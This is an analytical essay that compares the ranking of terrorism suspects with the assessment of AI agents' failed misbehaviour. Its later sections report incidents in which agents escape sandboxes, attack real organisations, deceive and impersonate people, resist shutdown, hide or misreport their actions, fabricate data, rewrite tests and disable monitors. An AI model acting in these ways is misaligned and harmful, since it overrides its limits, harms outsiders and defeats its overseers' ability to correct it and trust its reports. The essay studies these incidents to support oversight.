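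The result depends heavily on how many of the people screened are attackers. Someone who has already tried to kill is far more likely than a suspect's acquaintance to attack. The ten in the first row of this table and the 20% in the second are both invented.

| People screened | Future attackers among them | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person will attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
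| 23,000 suspects | 10 | 9 | about 1,150 | less than 1% |
| 100 failed attackers | 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% |

Lack of staff is a good reason to close the files of many marginal suspects, but not to stop watching someone whose attack failed. Europol's figures show that failed attacks are rare, and many of the attackers go to prison, which leaves few to watch. An attacker may stay free, though, if the police cannot prove a charge or mistake the attempt for a prank or an accident.

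### How MI5 ranked the bombers of 7 July 2005

Officers have to rank suspects on what they know at the time. An inquiry held after an attack starts with the killer's name, so every earlier mention of him looks like a clue. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the British parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, tried to allow for this in *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), which examines why MI5 had not stopped two of the men who bombed London on 7 July 2005.

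In early 2004 MI5 was watching Omar Khyam, who was planning to set off a fertiliser bomb in Britain. Over six weeks his group was in touch with more than 4,000 people by telephone alone. On three days in February and March, surveillance officers saw Khyam with Mohammed Siddique Khan, who would lead the July 2005 London bombers, and Shehzad Tanweer, but did not know who the two men were.

MI5 then sorted people into three classes. Those likely to be directly involved in planning an attack, or to know about one, were "essential". Those who associated with them, or who raised money for terrorism, were "desirable", and those with a more doubtful connection were "other". On 23 March MI5 heard Khan and Tanweer talking with Khyam, mostly about financial fraud, with a brief remark about the success of the Madrid bombings. MI5 rated the two men "desirable" and never put either under surveillance.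 Others in that class looked more dangerous, including a man believed to have given Khyam financial support who also knew the group's adviser on detonators.

These men were marginal suspects, and neither had tried and failed to carry out an attack in Britain, so MI5 could not have dismissed them for that reason. Their case does show how little a low rating may mean. The committee found that nothing MI5 knew at the time suggested they were more than small-time fraudsters with some minor contact with the plotters, but MI5 had not heard everything.

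On 21 February a hidden microphone in Khyam's car had recorded him describing a trip across the Pakistani border for an "operation". MI5 thought he was talking to his brother. Each officer listening live was monitoring several devices, and the transcribers who worked on the recording the next day were looking for signs of an imminent attack. It took the police about sixty hours to establish that at least three people had been in the car. They identified Khan's voice only in August 2005, when they already knew to listen for it.

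Khan's name had also come up elsewhere. *Could 7/7 have been prevented?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, counts at least six appearances before the attacks, under different spellings and addresses. They included calls to a phone linked to the plotters and the registration of a car that Khyam's visitors had used. The committee thought MI5 could have connected them, though not with complete certainty, with enough time and staff. MI5 replied that the combined records would still have contained no sign of an attack plan.

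That defence is reasonable for the weeks when Khyam might have set off his bomb at any moment, but weaker for the fifteen months between the arrest of his group and the London bombings. MI5 went back to the unidentified men once it had some staff to spare, and sent West Yorkshire Police twelve names and thirteen addresses. The police found nothing significant. In its earlier report, quoted in MayorWatch's *London bombing report published*, the committee said that "if more resources had been in place sooner" the chances of prevention could have been higher. It nevertheless called the decisions not to pursue the leads "understandable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Could 7/7 Have Been Stopped?*.

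Meanwhile, on 26 May 2005, six weeks before the bombings, officials had lowered the national threat level from "severe general" to "substantial". The Intelligence and Security Committee (2006) did not think this decision unreasonable given the intelligence available. But analysts can only count the plots they know about. As with the National Socialist Underground's years of silence, the lack of a known plot was reassuring only if MI5 would probably have discovered one if it existed.

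### What the reviews of the 2017 attacks found

By 2017 the British authorities had far more staff than in 2005 and had changed how they ranked suspects. Even so, three of the six men who carried out the attacks at Westminster, Manchester, London Bridge and Finsbury Park between March and June that year had been subjects of interest to MI5. David Anderson, a barrister and the government's former independent reviewer of terrorism laws, assessed the internal reviews by MI5 and the police and published his findings that December.

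MI5 had closed its cases on Khalid Masood, who attacked Westminster, and Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. Khuram Butt, who led the London Bridge attack, was under active investigation, but MI5 had twice suspended the work because it needed the staff for more urgent cases. None of the three was known to have failed in an earlier attack, so these cases too are evidence about marginal suspects. Butt's case also shows that keeping an investigation open gives little protection if nobody has time to work on it.

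MI5 came close to re-examining Abedi's case before the bombing. In the preceding months it twice received intelligence about him that it took to be innocent or to concern ordinary crime, but that later proved relevant to the attack. A search of closed files had also picked him out as one of a small number of people who deserved further examination. Officials had arranged to discuss them on 31 May, but Abedi attacked on 22 May. In 2023 the public inquiry into the bombing found that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that might have prevented it, because an officer had not reported one of the two pieces of intelligence quickly enough.

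Anderson's findings suggest that even after MI5 closes a file, new information should still reach someone who knows why it matters. They do not show that MI5 should have reopened all 20,000 closed cases.

### Between full surveillance and a closed file

An agency that lacks the resources to follow a suspect can still set a date to review his case and list the events that would reopen it sooner. It can also check his associates before closing the file and record why it rated him a low risk. These steps take some resources, but far fewer than surveillance.

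A **review date** keeps a file from being forgotten. If each file took two hours, reviewing 20,000 once a year would take 40,000 hours, which is about 25 full-time jobs. The evidence that such reviews work is mixed. The search correctly picked out Abedi, but the meeting came nine days too late. West Yorkshire Police's checks on the names from the Khyam case found nothing because they relied largely on the kinds of records that had already been searched without success.

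Checking on someone again later can also fail to identify a future attacker. Ali Harbi Ali murdered the British MP Sir David Amess in 2021. His school had referred him in 2014 to Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism. Police looked at his case again in 2016, a year after he left the programme, and found no terrorism concerns. A review published in February 2025 concluded that Prevent had let him go too quickly. A later check is more likely to be worthwhile if the officer has to find out something new, for example by speaking to the person or to someone who sees him often.

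Investigators can reopen a case when certain **named events** occur, without waiting for a scheduled review. For a failed attacker, these might include replacing lost materials, buying a gun, travelling to meet a known organiser or scouting another target. Some evidence suggests that such signals are useful. In February 2011 a chemical company and a freight firm separately reported Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas, who was then charged with plotting bomb attacks. The FBI has also checked buyers of guns and explosives against its watch lists since 2005, but these checks can only flag a suspect whose case is closed if his name stays on the list. The main drawback is false alarms, since most people who buy a gun or travel abroad are not planning to kill anyone.

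Officials have to consider incidents involving the same person together. Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024, in an attack that the authorities did not classify as terrorism. His teachers had referred him to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021, and each time officials closed the case. A review published in February 2025 found that they had closed it prematurely. They had given too much weight to his lack of a clear ideology and too little to the repeated referrals. A simple rule would be to send a second referral to a more senior officer, who must read the first.

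A **check for associates** takes the most work of these measures, because each contact has contacts of his own. In six weeks the police recorded 1,154 vehicles connected with Khyam, and most of the connections were innocent or irrelevant. The Intelligence and Security Committee also warned that investigating innocent people ever more deeply would usually be unjustified and might be illegal. But MI5 thought the principle useful, and after 2005, partly because of the July bombings, it began ranking whole plots and networks instead of individuals. French police found Reda Hame through another failed recruit. For a failed attacker, the check can start with the few people who supplied, taught or paid him.

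**Recording why the rating is low** takes a few minutes. "Minor fraudster" would have been a poor entry for Khan, because it gives a conclusion without the evidence. A better entry would have recorded that he had met an attack planner three times, that officers had heard him discussing fraud, and that nobody had fully transcribed the recordings. The next officer would have known what still needed checking. For a failed attacker, the entry should also include why the attempt failed. Poor records also make it hard to learn from mistakes. In June 2007, nearly two years after the bombings, the head of MI5 told the committee that references to Khan were still turning up which "had not in fact reached our records".

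Almost all the evidence for these measures comes from inquiries into attacks that happened. Investigators find missed warnings in the closed files of murderers, but they rarely read the thousands of files that officials were right to close. Brooks makes the same criticism of research on radicalisation, which often studies only people charged with terrorism and so cannot show what distinguishes them from others with similar beliefs. A security service could get better evidence by choosing closed files at random, giving half a fuller review, and comparing how often new information led it to reopen a case in each half.

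## Deciding whether an AI agent's failed misbehaviour is a mere fault

A company testing an AI agent can run the same model on the same task a hundred times and count how often it repeats the misbehaviour. It can also change one sentence of the instructions and see what difference that makes. Police cannot rerun a failed bombing to find out how often the bomber would light the fuse.

Developers need these experiments to find out what caused an agent's failed misbehaviour. If the cause was a software fault or a badly set-up task, correcting the error may be enough. But the model may instead have a disposition, a tendency that came from its training and recurs across separate attempts at a task when the circumstances encourage it.

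### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced such a case in the summer of 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents solve hacking challenges, and it ran seven models on them 122 times in all. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous behaviour to measure the most the models could do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs.

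| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only inside a secure, isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no evidence of real-world harm.

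The attack failed because people caught it, which is little evidence that the agent lacked skill. AISI thought that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

The reason for the agents' behaviour was less clear. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone. But the set-up may not fully explain the misbehaviour, because in some runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

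### What persists when there is no plan

An investigator can separate an agent's intent from its capability, much as with a person, by asking what outcome its actions were directed towards and how good it was at bringing that outcome about. This doesn't require deciding whether the model is conscious or wants anything. An agent that clumsily tries to deceive a maintainer shows that it is poor at deception, but this is no reason to expect it to be honest with the next maintainer.

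An AI agent differs from a human attacker in how the danger persists. Faisal Shahzad remembered his first bomb and had a date in mind for another. An agent often starts a run with no memory of earlier ones, so it need not have a lasting plan, and it makes little sense to ask whether it has given up. But every run starts from the same trained model, with whatever dispositions that model has, so stopping one run does not end the danger in the way that Shahzad's arrest ended the danger from him.

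In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, r was the chance that an attacker would be free and willing to try again. With an agent, the operators supply the next attempt themselves by starting another run. Let q be the chance that a run includes an attempt at some harmful action, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and N the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

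1 − (1 − qp)ᴺ

If an AI agent attempts misbehaviour in one run in a hundred and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success over 1,000 runs is about 10%. If a later model makes attempts just as often but succeeds one time in ten, the chance rises to 63%.

A developer that trains a new model in much the same way as the old one may, in a single release, pass on the disposition to misbehave to a far more skilled agent. Human attackers rarely improve so suddenly, because they have to practise.

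Developers usually respond to a failed attempt by closing the route the agent used. Whether this is enough depends on what caused the behaviour. Suppose agents go out of bounds in 8% of runs, 5% by route A, 2% by route B and 1% by route C. If the cause was specific to route A, such as a misleading instruction that pointed to it, closing the route reduces the total to 3%. If the model tends to look for any way through when the permitted ways fail, agents that would have used A may use B or C instead, and the total may stay close to 8%. Use of route A falls to zero in both cases, so an engineer who measures only route A will think the repair has worked.

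Five tests help to tell a fault in the set-up from a disposition.

| Test | Suggests a fault in the set-up | Suggests a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent again | The behaviour does not return in many runs | It returns at a fairly steady rate |
| Make the instruction clear | It stops | It continues |
| Close the route | The agent stops, or reports that it cannot finish | The agent looks for another route |
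| Look for concealment | The agent reports openly what it did | The agent hides or misdescribes it |
| Compare weaker and stronger models | It becomes rarer as models improve | It is as common in stronger models, or more so |

### Running the agent again

A few clean reruns prove very little. AISI's agents went out of bounds in about 8% of runs. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, five independent reruns will miss it about two times in three, and an engineer needs about 35 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After 100 clean reruns, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

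The AISI figures are also harder to interpret than they look in the table. The five models with no incidents had 44 runs in total, which is too few to rule out a rate of 6% or 7%. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and material it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. AISI said the 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity, and that it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was in other circumstances.

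Reruns are more informative when the investigator changes one thing at a time. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an automated investigator that reproduces a case of misbehaviour and then looks for its cause. In one scenario, Google's Gemini models were asked to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them, and they sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. When the investigator removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the rate fell to 0.2%. Removing the phrases that described the agent as powerful and its environment as sandboxed (sealed off) lowered the rate further.

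This is strong evidence that the wording triggered the behaviour, but similar wording in a real document could trigger it too. How much that matters depends on why the wording had this effect. The post on Gemini gives role-play as one cause of misbehaviour in such tests, since a model may correctly recognise that a scenario is staged and act the part of a misaligned AI. If that happened here, ordinary office documents are much less likely to trigger the behaviour.

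When a model recognises that it is being tested, the rate of misbehaviour measured in the laboratory may be too low or too high. Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but it sometimes misbehaved because it concluded that the test measured its skill at deception and that it ought to pass.

### Making the instruction clear

In 2025 two groups disagreed about whether models that resisted shutdown were only following confusing orders. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models simple problems to solve and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on working. In Palisade's first results, OpenAI's o3 did so in 7 of 100 runs in which the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown.

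Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the model had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority and were not trying to preserve themselves.

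Palisade replied with more experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish agreed that the strength and clarity of the instruction made a large difference. But some newer models interfered even when the instruction was explicit, and in some conditions the rate reached 97%. Models also disobeyed more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, which ambiguity alone does not easily explain.

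DeepMind's result is good evidence that the behaviour in the original experiment did not come from a survival instinct. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour was harmless, because operators cannot foresee every conflict between finishing a task and respecting a limit, and must rely on the model to stop when nobody has said which takes priority. A model that continues past a stop instruction just to finish some sums is still difficult to control.

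Unclear instructions do explain some incidents almost completely. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises reports OpenAI published in September 2026 on six cases of unexpected behaviour. In one case, a user asked for a list of large lakes with a source the agent could cite from its web browser. The agent had found the right answer by writing a program, so it uploaded its file to the internet to have something to cite. It should have asked the user first, but the odd request for a citation explains the upload, and a clearer request would probably have prevented it.

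### Closing a route

An agent that has merely misunderstood its task should stop or ask for help when it is blocked. In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs watched how agents responded to successive blocks, although it had not intended to test them on a real organisation's website.

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would do unauthorised things when faced with an impossible task. It asked them to get the official answers to nonexistent problems supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, an article on an Italian technology site, about forty agents began probing Epoch's live website on 20 October, looking for administrators' credentials and private records of the test. Epoch noticed and set up a hotline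 where the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours, Epoch had received 36,411 requests at an address it had set up for the agents and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees.

Trajectory Labs found out by rereading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. They agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents recognised they were on a copy and reached the real site. When the researchers blocked that route, an agent found another, and when they blocked all direct connections, an agent obtained public pages from the site through an outside service. Epoch agreed to take part in further experiments with internet access from 26 October, and its site received more than 65,000 requests. In a final round without any network, agents tried to switch off a simulated control that kept them offline, and succeeded in all three runs that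 finished.

Closing each route did not end the behaviour. But the instructions had ruled out the one acceptable response to an impossible task, reporting that it could not be done. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that these agents could find new routes when pushed, but weak evidence that they would do so for an ordinary user. Running the same task with permission to stop would help show whether they look for new routes without that pressure.

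There is also some doubt about which models were involved. Trajectory Labs identified them as Gemini, but Epoch said it had not checked this independently. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs admitted running the experiment without Epoch's consent and relying on the model's built-in protections without adding any of its own. It now recommends that researchers who test for misaligned behaviour use fully isolated environments, even for publicly released models and for tasks unrelated to computer security.

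Trajectory Labs had told its agents to persist, but agents have also worked around fixes without such instructions. Researchers quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* said that OpenAI's agents rebuilt an unauthorised message board by another method after the company deleted it.

In May 2026 another AI agent, a Gemini model, got into three outside companies' systems during a security test by the firm Irregular. Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, said the model had mistaken the sites for part of the test and had stopped hacking in all three cases (The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). Google has an interest in that account, but if it is right, a mistake about the limits of the test explains most of what happened.

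Anthropic's 2026 incidents were more mixed. In four evaluations, somebody had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Hindustan Times reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed, and that an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target and deleted records there. The accidental connection made all these incidents possible, but it doesn't explain why one model tried to stop and another deleted records.

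### Looking for concealment

An agent's openness about its misbehaviour afterwards is evidence of innocence, as openness would have been for the 21 July bombers. If an agent takes an unauthorised shortcut and reports it, the developer can easily correct the problem. Hiding the shortcut makes the problem harder to find, and the developer can no longer rely on the agent's reports of its other work.

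Models in similar circumstances can differ in whether they disclose their misbehaviour. Anthropic studied transcripts of agents that objected to experiments they had to run in an AI laboratory. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed part of an experiment so that it no longer tested what the researchers intended, let the run appear successful, and admitted the change only when someone asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. All of them overstepped, but a developer should worry much more about Gemini because it hid what it had done.

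One of OpenAI's six September reports describes concealment by many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol during its training. An agent on a long job writes a summary of its work so that it can continue when it runs out of room for text. The copies added instructions to these summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data without disclosing it. The recurrence across many copies suggests a disposition rather than a freak result.

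In another report, an agent used somebody else's access key without permission but still could not get the earnings figures a user wanted. It made up the figures and presented them as coming from the source the user had asked for. An investigator who looked only at the wrong numbers would record an ordinary error.

In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI cautioned that these cases were individual instances and did not reflect how often its models were misaligned.

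Concealment is not conclusive either. A model may learn to produce reports that look successful because trainers reward them, without any wider tendency to work against its users. In AISI's test, the Mythos 5 agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when somebody challenged its code in public, and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI could not establish when, or how far, the agent had recognised that it was dealing with real people. If it thought the whole exchange was part of the exercise, it would have seen hiding its tracks the same way. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it could not yet satisfactorily explain why some of its agents had interfered with the monitoring of their work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

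### Comparing weaker and stronger models

If misbehaviour comes from confusion, better models should get rid of much of it. The most careful argument that future failures will look like accidents comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is entirely bias. If its wrong answers change from one attempt to the next, its error includes a lot of variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when all errors are consistent, to 1, when none are.

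The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the last trend was noisy.

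The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. From all this, Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

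High incoherence would be reassuring about elaborate plots, but much less so about repeated incidents. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent goes out of bounds and 0, the result we want, if it does not. If the agent goes out of bounds with probability q, its average score is q, the squared bias is q², the variance is q(1 − q) and the total error is q. The incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is therefore 1 − q. An agent that goes out of bounds in 2% of runs has an incoherence of 98%, yet its operator should expect about twenty incidents in every 1,000 runs. An operator forecasting the number of incidents needs to know q, and high incoherence does not rule out repeated incidents.

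Hägele and colleagues also give a reason their results may not carry over to cases like AISI's. They thought their tasks had rewarded the models for what people wanted. Where training rewards something slightly different, they worry that this mismatch would eventually cause most of the errors as models improve, because other sources of error would shrink. A security challenge has this mismatch if it rewards finding the answer regardless of how the agent finds it.

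Some evidence on Gemini counts against the accident view. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the models can pursue a goal so hard that they ignore unstated limits, and that this tendency appears to grow stronger as the models become more capable. AISI's worst case was also a long and fairly coherent effort by one agent. A single case cannot refute an average over thousands of answers, but it shows that a long series of actions need not become incoherent.

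Counts of public incidents are a poor substitute for such comparisons. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March (Hindustan Times). The count would rise if people simply ran more agents or reported a larger share of incidents.

Developers should also measure separately how often a model attempts harm and how often those attempts succeed. Suppose an old model attempts harm in 2% of runs and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, while its successor attempts harm in 0.5% of runs and succeeds in 20% of those attempts. The successor causes harm five times as often, even though it attempts harm a quarter as often.

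### The dispute over fault and disposition

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind these incidents. She told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." In her view, this is the old problem of reward hacking, in which a system gets credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. In these cases, people had built agents to find weaknesses in software and put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm.

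Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. But in every case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents properly.

Both are right about the set-ups, and their advice would have prevented much of the trouble. But Mitchell's explanation doesn't fit some of the AISI runs well. The institute had asked its agents to hack a simulated network, but the agents tried to deceive a real person who had nothing to do with it. Reward hacking is also an odd thing to find reassuring, since a model that has learned to take unintended routes to a reward will probably keep taking them.

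Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, stresses that similar behaviour keeps appearing at different developers. They have strong commercial reasons to get rid of it but have not managed to, so he suspects that it is hard to remove and not a quirk of one company's training. He also says the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

Such incidents have recurred, but they are weaker evidence than the number of companies involved suggests. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all had incidents linked to the same testing firm, Irregular, so a single fault in the tests may account for much of the access the models had. An agent called ROME, which was not involved in those tests, is a better example. In December 2025, researchers working on it with Alibaba reported that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency.

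AISI's own researchers have warned against reading too much into such episodes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers credited their animals with too many human traits, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in the work on AI.

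A year later, AISI's incident report avoided some of these weaknesses. It gave the total number of runs as well as describing the striking ones, and its claims about what the agents had understood were cautious. It still had no comparison group of runs with correct prompts and a clear instruction to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had designed the exercise to compare two simulated networks.

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay on the blog Thing of Things, argues that people see inability where a system has learned the wrong goal. One example is a hypothetical military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned from its training pictures to shoot anyone wearing a hat. A drone with the second fault is much more dangerous, and improving its aim makes it worse. The essay also gives everyday examples, such as a coding agent that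 rewrites the tests so that its program passes. The agent could have left the tests alone, but its training had rewarded passing them.

A developer who finds that an agent could have done the job properly but did something else should not record the case as a lack of ability. A reader of the essay objected that if every departure from what we want counts as misalignment, the word covers all buggy software and no longer picks out the new danger of actively hostile machines. That is a fair objection to using the word so broadly, but the two drones differ however the word is defined.

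Much of the dispute comes from treating "fault" and "disposition" as alternatives, when a fault can cause a disposition. A wrong setting in a test environment is a fault that disappears when someone corrects it. A mistake in training is also a fault, but it produces a disposition in the model that is present wherever people use that model. A bug is therefore a reason to close a case only if it was outside the model.

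### Scripts that an agent wrote and never ran

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a few weeks earlier, after a reset of the text it was working from, an agent had written scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was uncertain of the cause but said the behaviour might stem from how it had trained models to resist prompt injections (hidden instructions that somebody plants in material an agent reads).

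The agent did not carry out the attack and nobody stopped it, so it was neither a failed attack nor a foiled one. The nearest human parallel is the people in the Secret Service study who went armed to find a public figure and left without firing. The study included evidence of how those people came to be there, but in the case of the scripts, it is unclear whether the agent was working towards anything. A reasonable guess is that they were an unusable fragment of its training.

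OpenAI can test its explanation in a way the Secret Service never could, by restarting the agent many times from the same point, with and without the suspected training, and counting how often such scripts appear. If they appeared only in models that had received the training, OpenAI would have found the cause and shown that those models are disposed to write such scripts, and it would need to correct every model trained that way. If none appeared in several hundred runs, the company could reasonably give the case lower priority, but it should keep the record in case another agent writes something similar.

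## Early signs at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, more than six weeks after they first escaped from their test environments. The technical report OpenAI published on 26 August covers what the agents did and some of what staff knew at the time, so an assessor can follow the case from the first failed attempt to serious harm.

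The agents worked in sandboxes that OpenAI had designed to keep them off the open internet. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package store that OpenAI ran on its own machines. Many of the agents shared one login to it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet and failed | Apparently nobody | None reported |
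| 26 May | Several agents reached the internet | An internal team saw some of it | None reported |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, a day after gaining administrator access to Artifactory | On-call responders | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocked Artifactory out | Responders, and leaders who did not know about the agents' message board | They repaired Artifactory, and evaluations resumed |
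| 8–13 July | Agents rebuilt the message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody until 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

### The failed attempt of 8 May

On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files from Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and eventually tried to get online through Artifactory. The attempt failed, and there is no sign that anyone noticed it.

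An engineer who had noticed the attempt would have found that a broken task gave the agent a reason to look for a way out, and that a defence stopped it. Fixing the spreadsheet task would not have shown what agents would do the next time a file was missing. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. On 13 May another agent looked for the same file on Hugging Face, using a user's login token that was already public. More agents found the notes and added their own, until they had a working message board.

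The failure on 8 May showed that one agent could not get out by one route. It was poor evidence about the other agents in training, which could try different routes and would soon be able to compare results. An assessor would probably have wrongly concluded that the agents could not help each other, because OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and nobody had yet seen them communicate.

OpenAI could hardly have investigated every failed attempt during training, since its later review covered millions of runs. But searching Artifactory for files that agents had no reason to write would have taken much less work. The earliest such file OpenAI has found dates from 20 April, eighteen days before the spreadsheet task.

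### The escapes of 26 May

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly using information from the message board. On the same day, agents doing unrelated work used six exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July attack.

Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was, whom the team told, or how it classified what it saw.

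The questions were much easier to answer by then, because several tasks had led to similar behaviour, the agents were skilled enough to get out, and they were helping one another. This kind of behaviour was also known. In the same month METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from sandboxes. OpenAI was among the companies that had supplied information for the study, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

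The agents went from failure to success in eighteen days, and they may not have needed more skill to do it. Even a very rare success becomes likely over enough runs, as the earlier formula showed, and here an agent that found a way out could also tell the others.

### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to exploit a known software weakness. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking for the test so that it could measure the most its models could do.

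The next day a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, and the agents kept control of Artifactory for another week.

The agents' task was to attack a particular program, but they had attacked the service that supplied their software. This may have looked less alarming than it was because some hacking was expected in a hacking test. The responders had direct evidence that the agents were cooperating. If the responders had also known what the internal team saw in May, they would have recognised a pattern that was at least a month old. They do not seem to have discovered the administrator access, so they probably also underestimated the agents'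 skill.

Pausing the run would have lost OpenAI some time and computing power, but this is a much smaller burden than police take on when they follow a human suspect day and night. A needless pause also wrongs nobody, so an assessor can tolerate far more false alarms with agents than with people. However, a team that gets hundreds of alerts cannot stop work for each one, and it is not known how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had to deal with that week.

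### The repair of early July

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, and it stopped working. Responders investigating on 5 July found an unauthorised user, unauthorised software and other signs that somebody had taken over the service with administrator powers. They opened a security incident, took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' logins. By the early hours of 6 July, they had rebuilt the service, closed the known route to administrator access and got it running again. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw the same day.

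This was a competent response to compromised software. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier, so they lacked the best evidence about whether the agents had help.

OpenAI's log for 6 July records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. Anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that the repair had worked. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory. By that afternoon, they had built a new message board using a different method.

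The rebuild had erased the old messages but could not change the model. The agents that rebuilt the board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board and the unintended internet access existed. The earlier comparison of faults and dispositions included a test that closes a route to see whether an agent looks for another. OpenAI had in effect run that test on a very large scale without planning to watch the result.

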